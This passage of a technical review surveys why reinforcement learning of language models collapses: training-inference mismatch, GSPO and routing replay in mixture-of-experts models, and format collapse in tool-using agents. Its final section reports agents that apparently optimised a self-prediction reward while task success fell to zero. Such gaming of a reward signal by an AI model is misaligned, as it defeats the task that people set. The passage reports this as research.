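Score centering removed all of the loss caused by 8-bit sampling but did worse than TIS when the weights were outdated. Marek and Ryabinin found the same pattern when they updated the sampling engine only every 64 steps. Rounding changed a token's log-probability by about 0.02 throughout training, so it added roughly the same bias to each update, and centering could subtract it. With outdated weights, the difference grew about a hundredfold. Each update moved the policy further from the sampling engine, which increased the bias in the next update.

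Importance weights can interrupt this loop until they become too uneven. A common measure of unevenness is the effective sample size. As a share of the batch, it equals $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ when the weights average 1. If half the tokens have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2, the effective sample size is one half, because only half the tokens count. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size dropped below one half at step 11, and from that step the TIS runs began to diverge from runs without a mismatch.

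Li and colleagues therefore used centering for the rounding error and PPO's clip for the outdated weights. They also updated the sampling engine whenever the effective sample size fell below one half. Each run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed only one update in 40 steps. Accuracy averaged 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without a mismatch. TIS with the same update rule averaged 36.6%, because one of its three runs collapsed.

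Li and colleagues found a nearly constant rounding error, whereas the mismatch grew in *Beyond Precision*. Outdated weights can't explain that growth, because the runs in *Beyond Precision* made one update per batch and sampled with the current weights. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps, with responses of at most 377 tokens, while the growth in *Beyond Precision* became severe at around step 300. Liang and colleagues also saw the mismatch increase over a long run with 8-bit sampling. Rounding errors could easily be steady at first and grow later, as the policy changes and its responses get longer.

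On this reading, the explanations are largely compatible. A mismatch biases the update, and the updated weights can make the mismatch worse. Score centering removes part of the bias, a lower learning rate limits how far each update moves the weights, and MIPU rejects some of the updates that the sampling engine doesn't reproduce. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to the results of VeXact, which has no mismatch to correct. None of these studies compared score centering with learning-rate halving, so it is still unclear whether noise or bias does more damage in long runs at ordinary precision.

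The mismatch is harder to correct for agents, because an early action changes what the agent sees and can do later. An action may look useless if the outdated policy never followed it up properly, even though the current policy would. Subtracting the drift doesn't fix this, because the advantages still reflect what the outdated policy did next. Bai and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps the current policy close to the one that generated the data. The table gives average final scores over three runs on WebShop, a text-based cooking game, the AppWorld tasks and BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions to move around and handle objects.

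| Method | WebShop | Cooking game | AppWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS with CISPO's rule | 0% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Masking whole responses | 47.3% | 97.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Token weights with PPO's clip | 74.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% | 1.8% |
| Score centering | 41.4% | 99.1% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Score centering, TIS and KL penalty | 74.8% | almost 100% | 14.0% | about 18% |

Masking whole responses did better than token-level TIS on all four tasks, the reverse of the result in *Beyond Precision*. This may be because a mask discards the responses that are furthest from the current policy, while TIS still trains on them. The penalty clearly helped score centering on WebShop, but token weights with PPO's clip did equally well there and almost as well on the cooking game. The paper's 14.3% improvement on AppWorld is a relative gain, from 12.3% to 14.0%, and the scores fit a test set of 57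 tasks, on which that is one extra task. The gain on BabyAI is much larger, although the agent still failed more than four-fifths of the time.

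## Mixture-of-experts models: Qwen's collapsing runs and the fixes

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small numerical difference can change which parts of the network, called experts, process a token. At each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of those spots, a rounding error or a single training update can swap them, and the token's probability can jump.

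### The Qwen team's report

In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues measured how much expert activation changes during training in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. After each reinforcement learning update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed. The importance ratio therefore compared the outputs of two partly different networks. These ratios, computed for each token, fluctuated drastically, and GRPO failed to converge.

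The team also found that when GRPO collapsed on very large models, the damage was often irreversible. Resuming training failed even when they went back to an earlier checkpoint and retuned settings such as the clip range, generated longer responses or used different problems. They published no figures for this, including how many times they tried or how far back they went. The earlier checkpoints may already have been damaged, or they may have been healthy and collapsed because the training method was still unstable. Only controlled restarts could distinguish between these explanations.

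In Verma's small-budget run on a mixture-of-experts model, plain GRPO collapsed at step 10 with a reward of −0.95. Verma blames this on experts changing, but other teams' runs took 60 steps or more to collapse, so something else may have contributed.

### One ratio for the whole response

The Qwen team's remedy was group sequence policy optimization, or GSPO. The reward belongs to the whole response, so Zheng and colleagues argue that the importance ratio should too. For response $y_i$ they define

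$$s_i(\theta) = \Big(\prod_t \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the usual ratio for token $t$. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts $s_i$ into PPO's clipped expression in place of the token ratios, so it keeps or drops a response as a unit.

The old probabilities are constants, so the gradient of $\log s_i$ is the average of the token gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$, and the gradient of $s_i$ is $s_i$ times that average. Leaving clipping aside, one response contributes

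$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}) \qquad\qquad \text{GSPO:}\quad \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,s_i\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

GRPO gives every token its own weight, while GSPO gives all the tokens in a response the same one.

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and a change of experts gives one token a ratio of 50 while the rest stay at 1. The sequence ratio is $50^{1/1000}$, or about 1.004. In its comparison, the Qwen team clipped GRPO's token ratios at 0.8 and 1.27, and GSPO's sequence ratio at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

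| Advantage | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Weights the odd token by 50 and the others by 1 | Weights every token by about 1.004 |
| Positive | Drops the odd token and keeps the others | Drops the whole response |

When the advantage is negative, GRPO gives one outlier token in a 1,000-token response nearly 5% of the response's total weight instead of 0.1%. GSPO avoids this, but when the advantage is positive, it discards the 999 normal tokens along with the outlier.

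GSPO's clip limits are very close to 1 because its ratio is an average over tokens, so a small change in the ratio can mean a large change in the probability of the whole response. A ratio of 1.0004 means that a 1,000-token response has become 1.49 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. Verma warns that developers who switch from GRPO to GSPO must also change the clip range. If they kept GRPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, a 1,000-token response could become about $10^{79}$ times as likely before the clip had any effect.

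In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO clipped about 100 times the fraction of tokens that GRPO did, but the model still improved more for the same amount of computation. GSPO also worked without routing replay, a technique GRPO needed to train the model at all. The team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

*Rethinking GSPO* (Liu, 2025) attributes the stability to averaging. If token log-ratios vary independently, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the response's length, so a few changes of experts hardly affect the average. Liu tested this variance prediction only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no experts. The prediction was off by a factor of 3.1, which Liu attributes to correlated tokens and uneven response lengths.

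GSPO has no effect on stability when the trainer makes only one update per batch, at least if the training engine computes both probabilities. Every token ratio is then 1, so the two gradients above are identical.

### An objection about the importance weights

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, suspect that GSPO works because of its clipping and doesn't need its importance weights. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, copying the new parameters to the sampling engine only after every eight updates. One run used a close copy of GSPO, and the other kept the same clipping rule but removed the importance weight $s_i$ from the gradient. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

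They call this result preliminary, but it fits their experiments with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without experts. In those experiments, removing the importance weights made almost no difference, while removing the clip led to collapse. Widening the clip range from 0.2 on each side to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning, and training remained stable except when all the data came from the starting model.

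The GSPO result is unsurprising because even in the example with a ratio of 50, $s_i$ differed from 1 by only 0.4%, so removing it could hardly change the update. For the 1,000-token response at the clip limit, $s_i$ is 1.0004, whereas an exact correction for stale data would be 1.49.

The objection does not refute all of the Qwen team's explanation. Zheng and colleagues attribute GSPO's stability partly to weighting tokens equally, and the weights are still equal without $s_i$. To show that the clip is what stabilizes training in a mixture-of-experts model, Yao and colleagues would also have needed a run that removed the clip but kept the equal weights.

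### Replaying the choice of experts

Routing replay, which GRPO needed, makes the updated policy use the same experts as the old policy. The training engine records which experts it activates when computing the old probabilities and activates the same ones when computing the new probabilities, so the importance ratio compares two versions of the same sub-networks. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that it could also limit how much of the model's capacity training uses.

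This version of replay does not use the sampling engine's routing, which may have sent tokens to different experts during generation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran about 20 million tokens through the sampling and training engines with identical weights. About 10% of routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

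Their method, rollout routing replay or R3, records the sampling engine's experts and makes the training engine use them throughout. If $I_i$ is 1 for the experts that the sampling engine chose and 0 for the others, and $z_i$ is the training engine's own router score, expert $i$ gets the weight

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model uses two experts per token. The sampling engine scores experts A, B and C at 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, so it picks A and B. The training engine scores them at 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001, so it would pick A and C. A difference of 0.001 thus changes which expert supplies about 27% of the layer's output. With R3, the training engine also uses A and B, but it still computes their weights from its own scores, which lets the router learn.

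R3 halved the KL divergence to 0.00075. Ma and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best average | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8% | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8% | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with R3 | 68.1% | None |
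| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO with R3 | 69.0% | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 66.2% | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 71.8% | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7% | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 69.2% | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 70.7% | None |

This is useful outside evidence that GSPO stabilizes training with several updates per batch. The single-update collapses show that experts can destabilize training even without stale data. R3 also helped in training a coding agent. Plain GRPO collapsed at about step 90 with a best score of 31.8% on a set of real software bugs, while the R3 run stayed stable and reached 38.6%.

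R3 made each training step only about 3% slower, but recording the chosen experts takes storage. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training framework that offers R3, each chosen expert in each layer requires one 32-bit integer for nearly every token. With 48 layers and eight chosen experts per layer, an agent's episode of 100,000 tokens needs about 150 megabytes.

The KL measurements also raise a problem for the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues at Qwen that GSPO could take its old probabilities directly from the sampling engine. They reasoned that a ratio for the whole response should tolerate small errors. A KL divergence of 0.0015 means that the training engine gives sampled tokens log-probabilities 0.0015 lower on average. A typical response would therefore start with a sequence ratio of about 0.9985, already below the limit of 0.9997, and GSPO would ignore it if its advantage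 were negative. To use the sampling engine's probabilities, developers would need a wider clip range or a closer match between the engines.

### When a token-level objective is justified

In July 2025, the Qwen team had called GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed. By December, Zheng and colleagues had worked out when such an objective is sound. The argument starts from the approximation described earlier, which replaces the product of a response's full token ratios, $q_t = 1 + \delta_t$, with a sum. Applied to the gradient of the true objective, it gives

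$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[R \prod_t q_t\Big] \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\Big(1 + \sum_t \delta_t\Big)\Big] \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t q_t\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole response and the averages are over responses from the sampling engine. The last two expressions have the same gradient because the sums differ only by the number of tokens minus one, which does not depend on $\theta$. Optimizing tokens separately therefore improves the reward for whole responses, provided that the approximation holds.

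The approximation can fail when a token is routed to different experts. If the change cuts the token's probability from 0.20 to 0.05, $\delta_t$ is −0.75, and products of such terms are no longer negligible. Replay keeps the $\delta_t$ small but introduces a different bias, because training optimizes a model with forced experts, while users get a model whose router chooses freely.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, trace this bias to individual parameters. If the current router would choose an expert that the recorded route leaves out, neither that expert nor the router's score for it gets a gradient from the token at that layer, so the router can't learn from the token whether the new choice was a good one.

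The original replay introduces bias later than R3. Before the first update on a batch, the old and current policies are identical, so the original replay forces the experts that the router would have chosen anyway, whereas R3 can change them. The original replay therefore leaves the first update on each batch unbiased, which is half of the updates if there are two per batch but only an eighth if there are eight.

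### Which recipe stayed stable

Zheng and colleagues tested these predictions on a fine-tuned version of the same 30-billion-parameter base model, using 4,096 math problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They sampled with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit numbers to make the mismatch severe. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of processor-hours.

Their basic method was a policy gradient with TIS weights and PPO's clip. It did not divide by response length, because doing so breaks the equality above. Each update used 1,024 responses, and the number of updates per batch varied.

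| Updates per batch | Best recipe | What went wrong with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mismatch weights, no replay | Without the weights, training collapsed quickly |
| 2 | Clipping and the original replay | Without clipping or without replay, training collapsed early |
| 4 | Clipping and R3 | The original replay could not keep training stable |
| 8 | Clipping and R3 | The original replay could not keep training stable |

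The team hypothesizes that the benefit of R3's better match outweighs the bias it adds only when there are many updates. This would explain the change from the original replay to R3, but the runs did not measure the bias separately. Dividing by response length left single-update training stable but lowered the final score.

The on-policy result conflicts with that of Ma and colleagues, whose single-update runs gained a lot from R3 and did not need TIS as well. In the Qwen experiments, R3 brought no gain with one update per batch, and training still collapsed quickly without the mismatch weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier work's shorter runs and 16-bit sampling may explain the difference. The sampling explanation is convincing, because R3 matches only the choice of experts. It leaves the rounding errors inside each expert, which the 8-bit sampling in the Qwen experiments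 makes larger.

Results from Jin and colleagues, who also sampled with 8-bit numbers, support this. With one update per batch, R3 lowered plain GRPO's score on AIME 2024 from 77.7% to 74.9% and raised three other scores by at most 1.8 percentage points. TIS raised all four scores.

The December experiments partly support the objection to GSPO. Clipping mattered when a batch was used for several updates, as the objection holds, but importance weights were essential in single-update training. Those weights corrected for the 8-bit sampling engine, whereas Yao and colleagues were mainly concerned with the change from an old policy to a new one.

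Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores. In a separate test on another mixture-of-experts model, three sets of initial training data from different teacher models also led to similar final scores. This suggests that a recipe helps mainly by letting the run continue long enough to reach that level.

### Predicting the next route

Recorded routes become outdated as the router learns. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tried to solve this with predictive routing replay, which records the experts the router is likely to prefer after the coming updates.

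Each router gets a small extra layer, the predictor, with weights $W_p$. If $h$ is the token's hidden representation at that point and $z_{\text{old}}$ holds the old router's scores, the model chooses its experts from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{old}} + h W_p\big)$$

The predictor's weights start at zero, so at first this is ordinary replay. The first update on each batch changes the router, and the predictor then trains to match the updated router. The improved predictions apply to the next batch. The chosen experts stay fixed within a batch, which keeps the importance ratios comparable.

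The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with original replay | GRPO with predictive replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 41.9% |

It is hard to see why prediction adds 9 points of accuracy when it changes the routing so little. At the end of training with two updates per batch, the recorded experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 88.8% of cases with ordinary replay and 91.5% with prediction.

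The baselines may have been weak. Plain GRPO with two updates per batch reached 31.0% on AIME 2024, while Ma and colleagues reached 50.6% from the same base model with one update per batch before their run collapsed. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. On two smaller mixture-of-experts models, prediction beat ordinary replay by 0.2 to 3.4 points, which is probably a more reliable guide to how much it helps.

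### Leaving the router alone

Jin and colleagues avoid replay's bias by letting the current router choose experts freely and discarding the responses whose routing has changed most. For each response and layer, they compare how often each engine used each expert, then average the differences over the layers. Among responses of similar length, they drop the 8% with the largest differences and apply TIS to the rest.

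They tested this with sampling and training running at the same time, so responses often came from an outdated policy. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps. The average of the best scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was 59.9% with TIS alone, 60.9% with R3 and 65.4% with filtering plus TIS. R3 prevented the reward from collapsing, but test accuracy declined late in training while the gradient norm rose.

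The comparison with R3 isn't quite fair, because the filtered run also used TIS and the R3 run did not. The gain over TIS alone is better evidence, although it would have been stronger with a control run that dropped 8% of responses at random. The filter also can't detect when two tokens in a response swap experts, because the total use of each expert stays the same and the measured difference is zero.

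*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives less weight to individual tokens whose routing has shifted too far, instead of dropping whole responses, and combines this with sequence-level ratios. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers froze the router during a much larger reinforcement learning run, with batches of about 25,000 agent episodes, to keep the load on each expert stable. Tokens can still switch experts when the router is frozen, because updates to the rest of the network change the representations that the router scores.

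## Tool-using agents that lose the format of their own calls

Tool-using agents have a weak point because a program has to read what they write. An agent requests a tool by writing a short block of structured text between special tokens, called control tokens, and ends its turn with another control token. If one of these tokens is in the wrong place, the program can't run the call.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. In a typical task, the agent books a flight, retrieves the invoice and posts about the trip. An episode could last up to 30 turns and earned a reward of 1 if the final state of the simulated system and the sequence of calls were both correct, and 0 otherwise.

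In the Qwen2.5 run, the reward suddenly dropped while the KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. Qwen3 was less unstable at first, but its gains were small and didn't last. By the end of training, Qwen2.5's score had fallen from 3.5% to zero and Qwen3's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

At first, the model in the Qwen2.5 run kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. As the run broke down, stray pieces of tool-call markup appeared in the model's replies. Eventually most outputs consisted of the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

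GRPO can't repair a policy once every attempt earns the same reward. *CIGPO* (2026) reported this problem in an agent that answered questions from documents. By step 200, every answer broke the required format and received the minimum reward of −2, so the advantages and the policy loss were zero.

Hao and colleagues identified which tokens gained probability but not why. Two settings probably made drift easier. The group size was eight, and at a success rate of 3.5%, about three-quarters of such groups contain no success to learn from. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so making a response ten times as likely as under the reference model lowered the reward by only 0.0002.

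### A collapsed model that works in another format

Hao and colleagues checked whether the model had lost its ability to use tools by testing it on ACEBench, a second tool-use benchmark. They ran the benchmark once in Qwen's own call format, which they had used in training, and once in a different format. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, other format |
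|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

After GRPO, the model scored zero in the format it had trained on but almost as well as before in the other format. If training had destroyed its ability to choose a tool and fill in the arguments, both scores should have dropped, so this is good evidence that the collapse was largely tied to the format. The test can only show that the ability to handle simpler requests survived, because even the untrained model scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the other format.

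### What supervised training changed

Supervised training on worked solutions had the opposite effect. It raised the BFCL-V3 score but left the model unable to use the other format. It also kept the later GRPO run stable, but GRPO added only half a percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from the supervised stage.

The same preparation wasn't enough for Qwen3. Supervised training raised its score from 12.5% to 20%, but GRPO then reduced it to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute this to an inconsistent prompt. To turn off Qwen3's reasoning mode, they inserted an empty reasoning block before each action during reinforcement learning, but the supervised examples had no such block. They also removed the block when computing updates. If the training engine then scored each token in a different context from the one in which the model generated it, this created a mismatch like the one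 behind the Qwen3-14B crashes, even without rounding error. Verma warns of a similar bug in QwQ-32B's standard prompt template.

The most successful remedy was to alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised training. After each round of GRPO, the team collected the tasks on which every attempt had failed and trained the model on correct solutions to them. A second version added written reflections, in which GPT-5 mini analyzed the agent's attempts and described how to handle similar cases. The reflections helped Qwen2.5, but Qwen3 scored 23.3% without them and 19.5% with them. The reflections also add knowledge from a much stronger model, so their benefit may not come only from protecting the format.

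Mixing the guidance directly into GRPO's batches failed. Replacing one of the eight episodes in each group with a correct solution left Qwen2.5 at 1.5%. Giving the model hints while it sampled, then removing them for the update, left it at zero. Both methods train the policy on text that it didn't generate from the prompt used in the update.

Both alternating methods scored below the untrained Qwen2.5 on ACEBench in both formats. The supervision protected the call format and improved performance on the benchmark used for training, but with some loss of performance elsewhere.

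### Why many turns make training fragile

Small formatting errors add up over a long episode. If each turn has a 1% chance of containing a malformed call, 74% of 30-turn episodes have no such error. If the chance is 5%, that share falls to 21%. One bad marker near the end can make the agent lose its reward for everything it did correctly up to then.

The context also contains tool output, which the model didn't write. Developers normally leave this output out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its tools, but the output still affects what the model writes next. *SimpleTIR* tested the effect of extra turns by training Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training was smooth when the model could write only one response, but when it could read the program's output and continue, performance collapsed and the gradient norm repeatedly spiked.

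Part of the reason is that unfamiliar tool output leads to unlikely tokens, whose gradients are large even when the importance ratio is 1. For a sampled token $c$, the gradient with respect to the scores before the softmax has a length proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P(j)$ is the policy's probability for token $j$. If the sampled token had a probability of 90% and the rest was thinly spread, the square root is about 0.1. If it had a probability of 1% while another token had 95%, the square root is about 1.37, nearly 14 times as large.

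*SimpleTIR*'s remedy is to drop an entire episode from the update if it contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table gives the best scores within 1,000 updates.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Dropping the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Dropping the tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
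| Stopping at a void turn but keeping the episode | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Dropping episodes with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |

These results only partly support the unlikely-token explanation, because removing those tokens directly barely helped. Dropping the whole episode also avoids penalizing its good early turns for the later breakdown, and this may matter more.

The filter did less well when other teams tested it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained two smaller Qwen models on mathematics and compared the filter with a form of GRPO that normalizes rewards over turns. The filter averaged 27.5% to the GRPO variant's 28.6% on one model, and 39.7% to 39.9% on the other.

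### Lazy likelihood displacement in search agents

Search agents can deteriorate for many updates before their calls break. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* describes training four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training followed an open recipe called Search-R1, and all four models collapsed within 300 steps under plain GRPO.

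The paper attributes this to lazy likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the likelihood of correct responses or raises it only slightly. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had defined the problem for single-turn GRPO and linked it to the falling probability of preferred answers in DPO.

Two episodes from the search runs illustrate the cause. Asked who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final, the agent searched with almost the same query in both and found much the same passages. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in one episode, which was correct, and "North Queensland" in the other, which the checker marked wrong. GRPO therefore rewarded the search in the first episode and penalized it in the second. If every episode in a group starts with the same query, the advantages on that query sum to zero, so GRPO gives even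 an excellent query no net reinforcement.

As the agent learned to search, more of its wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers did.

The penalties then start to interfere with correct responses. As in DPO, similar hidden representations strengthen the interference. According to the paper's theory, overlapping prediction errors do too. For the same token in almost the same context, the overlap is roughly $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It is 0.01 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.49 at $p = 0.3$. Once penalties outweigh rewards on shared text, lower confidence makes each further penalty more damaging, which the paper calls a death spiral.

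In the plotted run, the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed at first while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell steadily while the reward kept rising and the gradient norm looked normal. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradient exploded and the reward dropped.

A separate test measured the effect of a single GRPO update on one question at a time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. This shows that GRPO itself was lowering their likelihood, although the test used only 50 questions.

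### Preventing the fall in likelihood

The proposed remedy, LLDS, penalizes such drops. For token $y_k$, let $\Delta_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)$, which is positive if the token has become less likely since the policy sampled it. The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{turns}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

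where $N$ is the number of tokens in the protected responses, which are those with an advantage of zero or more. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ turns the penalty on only if the turn as a whole has become less likely. Suppose two tokens in a turn fall by 0.3 and 0.1 in log-probability and a third rises by 0.2. The total has fallen by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.4 before scaling. If the third token had risen by 0.5, there would be no penalty.

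With $\lambda = 0.01$, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed at about step 220 instead of 200. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training stayed stable through step 500, where the plot ends. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for this model, and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. Adding the regularizer to GSPO, which uses a single ratio for the whole response, also raised accuracy, from 33.1% to 45.1%.

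The largest claimed gain, a relative 45.2% for the smaller base model, doesn't match the reported scores, which rose from 31.2% to 44.0%, a relative gain of 41%. That result also required a variant with a weaker penalty on the final answer, because the model otherwise searched only once per question. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse, so much of the improvement may be due to longer training.

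Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested both remedies on search agents with the same data and search system. They dated a collapse to when the reward fell below 80% of its peak for five consecutive steps.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Step 58 of 205 | Step 40 of 205 | Step 292 of 410 |
| Dropping episodes with void turns | Step 65 | Step 54 | Step 310 |
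| Likelihood regularizer | No collapse | No collapse | No usable model |
| Wu and colleagues' method | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

The filter delayed collapse by at most 18 steps. In the earlier search runs, the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the likelihood fell, so a filter for broken turns would have had little to remove until the damage was well advanced. The regularizer failed on Qwen2.5-3B, although it worked in the original paper. Wu and colleagues suspect that it restricted exploration too much.

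### Separate causes or one process?

Wu and colleagues link falling likelihood to confused control tokens. In their runs, PPO's clip acted mostly on the tokens of the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Every episode contains this marker, so it received rewards and penalties whatever the agent did next. When they moved it into the prompt and stopped training on it, Qwen2.5-7B completed all 205 steps, although about 7% of its outputs were still nearly nonsensical. They eliminated these outputs by weakening the penalties on useful searches and balancing the positive and negative advantages on final answers.

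Without those changes, the agent first wrote garbled text and then repeated a few tokens, often pieces of the same marker. Entropy rose while the text was garbled and fell during the repetition, so the fall did not mean the agent had recovered. Wu and colleagues compare the repetition to DPO's squeezing effect, which favors outputs that are already likely. The same effect could explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up writing little except control tokens.

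*When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes another way for penalties to accumulate. Agents tend to retry after a failed call, and wrong episodes contain more retries. If wrong episodes have more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, the total advantage on tool calls is negative, even when most episodes succeed. In the paper's runs, the agent kept using tools about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to execute. Part of the paper's remedy is to keep training on calls from earlier successful episodes, much like the supervision that helped Hao and colleagues' agents.

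*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a sharp fall in importance ratios. This is largely the same observation, because a token's ratio falls below 1 when the token has become less likely since it was sampled.

Most of these accounts therefore seem to describe parts of one process. GRPO penalizes whole episodes, including text that successful episodes share, so that text becomes less likely and noise or control tokens become more likely. Unfamiliar tool output and long episodes speed this up. The mismatch between engines is a separate cause, since the VeXact experiments produced collapses without any tools, but it could push an agent into the same decline.

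The control-token collapse is the case least certain to fit this explanation. Hao and colleagues didn't report how the likelihood of correct calls changed, and their agents succeeded so rarely that a lack of positive examples may have been enough to cause the collapse. Training the same agents with the likelihood regularizer would test this directly. If their calls still broke down while correct responses remained as likely as before, control-token confusion would need a separate explanation.

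## A collapsed agent that no restart revived, and other attempts at recovery

Once an agent fails at every attempt, GRPO has no successes to reinforce, but changing the training might still help the agent recover. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) tried several such changes on agents whose success rate had fallen to zero. The study lists 74 training runs, a few of which were unfinished when the paper came out. Before the main runs ended, Wang published digital fingerprints of the predictions about them so that nobody could change the predictions afterwards. Some were wrong, including one that the largest model would collapse last.

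Most of the runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a household task. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing and 0 for failing.

### Perfect prediction, zero success

Because successes are rare in such games, developers often add a smaller reward at every step. Wang's agents earned theirs by predicting what they would observe next, such as their location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared each prediction with the game's actual output and gave it an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in accuracy from one step to the next:

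$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. This total cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for finishing the task. By a well-known theorem, rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged if $\Phi$ doesn't depend on the policy. That condition failed here, because $\Phi$ was a score of the policy's own predictions.

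All three models collapsed. The last column gives the success rate of ordinary GRPO, without the prediction reward, in a final test of 140 games.

| Model | Highest success rate | Zero success from step | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.8% | 30 | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% | 85 | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 65 | 45.0% |

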